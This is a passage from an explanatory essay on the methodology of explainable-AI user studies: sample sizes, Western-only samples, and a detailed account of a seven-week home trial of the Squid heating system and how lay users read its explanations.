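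This rule applies only to reading an explanation. Crowd workers can't show whether an explanation improves experts' decisions, because experts combine it with knowledge that crowd workers lack. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* cites a study by Paleja and colleagues in which explanations improved novices' performance but worsened experts' performance. If the study had tested only novices, the researchers might have recommended the explanations to everyone.

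Mehrotra and colleagues gave the same policing task to 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 crowd workers, who had to choose among possible crime hotspots with an AI system's help. To narrow the gap in knowledge between the two groups, they also gave everyone investigation notes like those officers use, describing, for example, where earlier offenders had escaped. The notes gave crowd workers some of the facts an officer would have, but the crowd workers still lacked an officer's sense of how far to trust those facts.

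Combining text with a visual explanation raised the retired officers' trust in the AI but did not improve their decisions. No format helped participants to trust the system appropriately. The result for the officers is uncertain because the researchers split participants across four conditions, with only about three officers in each. A comparison of two groups of three has 80% power only for differences of about 2.3 standard deviations or more. The retired officers were also stand-ins for serving officers, who were hesitant to take part because of the debate about the EU's AI Act. Most of the retired officers had held senior posts, so they may not represent the junior officers who would use such a system.

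Some papers never specify whom the explanation is for, so readers can't tell whether the participants were suitable. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) found this problem in studies of loans, university admissions and criminal justice, where the explanation could have been for either the person making the decision or the person affected by it. Researchers therefore have to decide on the audience before choosing participants.

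### Three principles and what they cost

Peters and Carman propose three principles for better user studies. First, journals should require researchers to justify their sample size where feasible, preferably with a power analysis. Second, researchers should ask participants about any background that could affect the results, such as technical expertise, and report it. Third, they should state how far their conclusions apply. For example, instead of "Explanations lead people to view errors as being 'less incorrect'", they would write that explanations led the participants to view errors this way.

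The first of these principles could make user studies more expensive, when researchers already run too few, because a power analysis may show that a study needs hundreds more people. Among the 220 papers, those that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples. But Peters and Carman also accept limited funding or a shortage of participants as a justification, so a team that could find only eight loan officers could give that as its reason.

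That makes the principle practical, but researchers can also satisfy it without improving anything. They could make it more useful without extra resources by reporting the smallest effect their study could reliably detect, so that readers don't make too much of a null result.

The second principle adds a few questions to a study, as in the credit card experiment. Comparing subgroups by their answers is expensive, for the reasons given in the discussion of numeracy, but reporting the answers is not. The third principle adds only a few sentences to a paper, though it may make the paper less attractive. Peters and Carman suggest that researchers overgeneralise partly because they need to persuade journals and funders that their work is important. Journals and funders could favour a team that claims to have learned about people in general over one that limits its claims to 200 British crowd workers,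 so journals have good reason to apply the same rule to everyone.

With more careful wording, readers would still not know whether a finding applies elsewhere. Peters and Carman found no significant link between broad conclusions and larger samples in quantitative papers (p = 0.061), although they found a weak but significant one when they excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed (p = 0.027). Even a sample of ten thousand people from one platform could give a poor estimate for refused loan applicants, however precise it was for that platform's users.

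### Western participants

Most samples are also culturally narrow. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 206 user studies and found that most had sampled only Western populations and ignored relevant cultural differences, yet drew conclusions about people more generally. They also examined more than 30 literature reviews, most of which did not mention the problem.

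They argue that this matters because psychologists have found cultural differences in how people explain behaviour. In experiments, participants from the United States tended to explain a person's actions by their character or beliefs, while participants from countries such as India, China and South Korea put more weight on social roles, norms and circumstances. Many XAI systems describe a model's decision as if it came from a mind. For example, a bank might write to an applicant, "The system is confident that you would not repay." It could instead refer to the system's role: "The system's task is to refuse loans above a set level of risk."

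No study in Peters and Carman's review had tested whether people from different cultures respond differently to these two kinds of explanation. The argument relies on research about how people explain human behaviour, and people may think about software differently. Peters and Carman also warn that people within any country vary a great deal, so a bank shouldn't choose a letter by the applicant's nationality. It could instead test both versions, in customers' own languages, in each country where it lends.

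## What did seven weeks in people's homes show about lay users?

Most of the lay users described so far saw an explanation once, for a few minutes, and the decision it explained usually didn't affect them. McAreavey and colleagues had 18 people in 10 English households live with an AI system called Squid and its explanations for seven weeks in early 2023. Squid controlled one radiator in each home through a smart valve. It learned how warm people wanted the room at different energy prices, then changed the temperature as the price changed.

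### Two earlier thermostats

Yang and Newman had already interviewed 23 people from 19 US households with a Nest, a commercial thermostat that builds a schedule from the changes its users make (*Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, 2013). Ten of the households also kept diaries. One man turned the temperature down for a visiting daughter who was pregnant and disliked the heat, and the Nest treated this as a new routine. Another switched off the feature that detects whether anyone is home, but still walked past the thermostat once an hour for six hours to make sure it registered him.

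Users liked the Nest's display and remote control but struggled to work out what the thermostat was learning from them. They seldom wanted to know unless something went wrong. Yang and Newman therefore recommended "incidental intelligibility", putting small pieces of explanation into tasks that people are already doing.

In *It is too Hot*, Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016) gave 30 UK households a thermostat called SmartThermo for four weeks. The energy prices were simulated, but each household paid for its heating from a £100 budget and kept whatever was left. Two versions of the thermostat learned how users responded to prices, but some users thought they were learning the times of day when they wanted heat. An antiques dealer described what the thermostat was learning more accurately than two doctoral students in computer science. The students had a different version, so the comparison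 isn't fair, but it is a reason not to infer understanding from occupation. Alan and colleagues suggested regularly notifying users of what the system had learned, and Squid included something similar.

### A model with two numbers

Squid copied SmartThermo's method, which fits a straight line:

temperature = preferred temperature if energy were free − price sensitivity × price

Every household started with a preferred temperature of 22°C and a sensitivity of 0.245°C per penny. When energy costs 20p per kilowatt-hour, the line gives 22 − 0.245 × 20 = 17.1°C. If someone finds this too cold and chooses 20°C, Squid keeps the room at that temperature for an hour and then goes back to the line, which has moved because of the new choice.

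The line doesn't move all the way to 20°C, because the model treats each choice as a noisy sign of what the person wants. The share of the gap that it closes depends on two variances, one for the uncertainty about the line at that price and one for the noise in a single choice. With the study's starting values, these are 3.8 and 3.03:

share of the gap closed = 3.8 / (3.8 + 3.03) ≈ 0.56

The gap was 2.9°C, so the line rises by about 1.6°C at that price. Both of its numbers change, which alters the temperature at other prices too:

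| Energy price | Before the adjustment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 22.0°C | 22.2°C |
| 10p | 19.6°C | 20.4°C |
| 20p | 17.1°C | 18.7°C |
| 30p | 14.7°C | 17.0°C |

Each household had five of these lines, or profiles, for nights, mornings, weekdays, evenings and weekends. SmartThermo had only one, and some of its users had complained that they wanted different temperatures at night.

Researchers often assume that people can understand a glass-box model just by looking at it. Squid was about as easy a test of that assumption as possible, because its model had only one input, price. A feature attribution would always have attributed the output entirely to price, and a counterfactual would have been another point on the same line. McAreavey and colleagues reasoned that if lay users couldn't follow this model, they would be unlikely to do better with a more complicated one. Success with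 Squid would be much weaker evidence that they could follow complicated models. Even this model had two properties that are hard to convey, the uncertainty in its estimates and the fact that it changed every time someone used it.

### Screens, training and interviews

Each household used Squid on a small tablet. At the end of the first phase, participants ranked six parts of the app from 6 (most used) to 1 (least used). Five couples ranked them together and eight people ranked them alone.

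| Part of the app | What it offered | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Control panel | Current temperature and price, with a slider to change the temperature | 6.00 |
| Schedule | Times when each profile applied | 4.08 |
| Profile page | A chart of the line, the preferred temperature if energy were free, and a gauge of price sensitivity | 3.15 |
| Time-slot chart | Coming prices and the temperatures Squid would set | 2.31 |
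| Notifications | A log in plain language of every change and the reason for it | 2.15 |
| Main explanation screen | Four interactive charts of the model and its history | 1.46 |

The researchers visited each home three times. On the first visit they installed the valve and gave half an hour of training, followed by four one-minute videos. For the next three weeks people used Squid normally. On the second visit the researchers interviewed them for about 50 minutes and trained them to look for faults. During the last four weeks the researchers tampered with each household's system six times without warning, always making the room colder than it should have been. Participants wrote a diary entry whenever they suspected a fault. In a final interview of about an hour, they described how they had looked for faults. The researchers also held short weekly calls with each household and logged what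 people did in the app.

### The screen that few people opened

The main explanation screen contained the most information about the model and ranked last, partly because people could reach it only through a link on the profile page and it had no controls. But several participants didn't want it. Kevin said he didn't want to know how the algorithm worked as long as he was comfortable, and Barış thought four graphs were too many for a radiator. Others liked the charts and understood them reasonably well, but seldom looked at them.

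The researchers accidentally contaminated the records of which pages people visited, so the evidence on page use comes from what participants remembered. The logs of temperature changes were unaffected. Households changed the temperature about 31 times on average in the first phase, which fits their ranking of the control panel as the part they used most.

### What people understood and misread

Most participants could read the line chart on the profile page. Simone explained that the line should slope down because the target temperature falls as the price rises. People liked the chart of a whole day's prices and temperatures, which showed what they would feel. The main explanation screen repeated the line chart with an uncertainty band added, but no participant noticed that the two charts showed the same thing.

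The bands confused people most. Maya thought the band around the line showed the household's comfort zone, from its desired minimum to its desired maximum, but it showed how unsure the model was. Naadir seemed to understand the band but was surprised that it was almost 10 degrees wide. The model's fixed allowance for noise explains much of that width. If the band was meant to cover 95% of choices, it could never have become narrower than about 7°C, however often Naadir used the slider. Someone who expected the band to shrink as Squid learned would eventually have concluded, wrongly, that Squid wasn't learning much.

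The phrase "preferred temperature if energy were free" caused a different problem. Simone always chose 19°C and wondered how Squid had arrived at something over 20°C. Suppose she chose 19°C at prices of 8p, 12p, 16p and 20p. A line fitted to her choices alone would be flat at 19°C. But the line from Squid's equations would still start at 21.8°C, because four choices are not enough to outweigh the starting values. The temperature shown as her preference would have come mostly from the researchers' default.

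The gauge did worse than the line chart, although it was meant to be simpler. Its dial pointed to one of four blue-green segments for typical price sensitivity or to a red segment at either end. The left red segment meant the household chose warmer rooms when energy cost more, and the right one meant it was unusually sensitive to price. Aris thought red meant "you are spending everything", while Barış thought the left red segment meant they were keeping the room cold. Ender objected to a low reading because he looked for special offers and considered himself careful with money.

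Carrie, who lived frugally and kept her home cool, saw the dial go into the red and guessed that she had turned the heating down one evening when energy was cheap. Her guess is consistent with the arithmetic, since from the starting values a single choice of 17.5°C at 8p is enough to push the dial into the right red segment. One choice is not enough to distinguish a preference for a cooler room from a reaction to the price, and the model attributes part of the difference to each. A faithful display of the model's estimate could therefore misdescribe the person.

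Naadir and Wiola questioned whether the line should be straight. They thought the temperature should fall along a curve as the price rose, or level off at some minimum. They had no training in machine learning, but they knew how they liked to heat their home, and the chart was clear enough to show them that the model didn't match their preferences.

### Looking for faults

The notifications ranked second from last in the first phase, but became the main tool for finding faults in the second. The log was useful when people had a specific question, such as whether someone else had changed the temperature. Every participant thought faults were easiest to notice when they left an obviously false entry in the log. Faults caused by wrong prices were much harder to notice. Many people only scanned the log for changes they hadn't made and ignored the reasons given in the other entries, where they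 could have found the remaining faults.

Some participants used what they knew about the model to judge whether something was wrong. Maya once suspected a fault because the temperature was 15°C, which her household never chose. She then saw on the line chart that the model gave 15°C at about 30p, and correctly decided that nothing was wrong. Simone and Maya each recognised a wrong-price fault by reasoning that the model was behaving sensibly for the price displayed, so the price must be false. Klara, by contrast, took a red reading on the gauge as proof of a fault, though Carrie's own choices often turned her gauge red.

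These cases show that an explanation can help a lay user find a fault, but not how often it does. McAreavey and colleagues did not report a detection rate for each feature, and every household had the same explanations, so there was no comparison group. Participants also knew that faults were coming and could earn a £10 voucher for each one they diagnosed, which gave them more reason to read the log than people with an ordinary thermostat have.

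The faults also discouraged people from teaching the system. The usual fix was to reset a profile, which erased everything it had learned. Households reset single profiles 0.7 times on average in the first phase and 6.1 times in the second. Ernesto eventually stopped retraining his profile because he expected another fault to undo the work.

### Did the explanations improve understanding?

McAreavey and colleagues found nobody who thought Squid learned times of day instead of responses to price, a mistake some SmartThermo users had made. They suggest that Squid's design, including its explanations and separate profiles, may have helped, but acknowledge that they can't establish this from two separate studies. The difference could also be due to the training or to chance. If one household in five were prone to the mistake, a sample of ten households would include none of them about 11% of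 the time.

*In pursuit of thermal comfort* (Vasalou, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same trial, is less encouraging. It covers the first phase, including an eleventh household that did not complete the study. Most people set the temperature for comfort and took little notice of the price, so Squid gradually learned to do the same. Yet some continued to describe Squid as balancing comfort against cost, as if their own choices had not changed it. Sam tried settings as far apart as 7°C and 18°C, didn't realise that Squid was learning from them, and then worried that it was unstable.

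Both papers quote the same remark by Ernesto, who described a kind of negotiation in which the AI lowers the temperature to save money and the household tells it when the room is too cold. McAreavey and colleagues treat this as an accurate description of the model. Vasalou and colleagues use it as an example of people overlooking the effect of their own tight control. Both readings are reasonable. Ernesto knew the general rule, so he would have got full marks on a test that covered only how Squid works, but he may not have known how that rule had changed in his own home.

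### What a twenty-minute online study would have missed

People who had the charts in their own homes seldom opened them. An online experiment that showed participants the line chart and asked what happens when the price rises would not have revealed this. Most participants would probably have answered correctly, and the researchers might have concluded that the explanation worked. An experiment that puts an explanation on the screen can measure whether people understand it, but not whether they would have looked for it.

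A short study would also have missed that people used different features once they had a reason to investigate. A study of everyday use alone would have made the notifications look almost worthless. Yang and Newman found the same pattern with the Nest. Some people also needed time to learn, such as Carrie, who found the main explanation screen confusing at first but got better at reading it.

Daily life also made Squid harder to train. Theo said that when he changed the temperature he was thinking about the present and forgot that the choice would affect later settings. Ernesto often remembered Squid only after his son was in bed, when the morning profile he wanted to train was no longer active. In pilot tests, each profile needed four or five choices at different prices, or about 25 in all. Vasalou and colleagues describe this training as hidden work that was hard to fit around a family's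 routine.

People in a household also explain things to one another, sometimes wrongly. Maya had begun to work out how the gauge related to one of the charts when Barış offered a mistaken interpretation, and she started to doubt her own. An online study that tests people one at a time would have recorded her interpretation without his influence.

The home study showed that the gauge confused people, but ten households were too few to show how much worse it was than the line chart or whether a better label would have fixed it. An online experiment could have compared the two by randomly assigning 175 people to each and scoring their answers.

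### What ten households cannot show

The researchers gave Squid energy prices from 2019 instead of live ones. Energy was so expensive in early 2023 that the live tariff was almost always at its cap of 35p, which would have left Squid with few price changes to respond to. Participants still paid their normal bills, and Klara said she forgot about Squid's prices altogether. The researchers found no statistically significant tendency for any user to choose lower temperatures at higher prices, so Squid was explaining a trade-off that its users may not have been making. People whose bills depended on the model might have paid more attention to the charts, as SmartThermo users did to their estimated monthly cost. Squid had no such estimate because the researchers couldn't make one accurate enough.

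Jensen, Kjeldskov and Skov studied eight households using a system that shifted electricity use for heating to cheaper times. The system cut the price by 6.8% to 16.9%, but the researchers still found a conflict between its design and how people used their heating.

Squid also controlled only one radiator in each home, and Maya said she would have been more vigilant if it had controlled them all. The researchers chose the tablet late, after designing the app for larger screens, and it could not display all four charts on the main explanation screen at once. That screen was meant to let people see how one choice affected everything else, so some of the low engagement may be due to the device.

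Seven weeks is long for a study of explanations, but people live with a heating system for much longer. *HeatDial* (2016) followed five families for six months and found that automation affected their engagement and that they needed more feedback on what the system was going to do. The Squid study was too short to show whether people would have stopped reading the notifications after a winter without faults.

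The study's most important limit is who took part. The researchers had hoped to recruit 20 households from social housing, but ended up with 10 middle-class ones, nine of them through personal networks. All but one participant had been through higher education, and all described themselves as confident with technology. They were lay users, but the study did not test how people with low numeracy, literacy or technological competence would fare. As with the legal experts in the previous section, the participants' trouble with the gauge and the uncertainty bands is stronger evidence about less confident readers than their success with the line chart.

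The researchers did not decide in advance how many interviews it would take to reach saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes. They judged afterwards that they had reached a level of saturation. That may be true for households like these, but more interviews with similar people would not have shown what someone who avoids charts, or has never used a tablet, would make of Squid.
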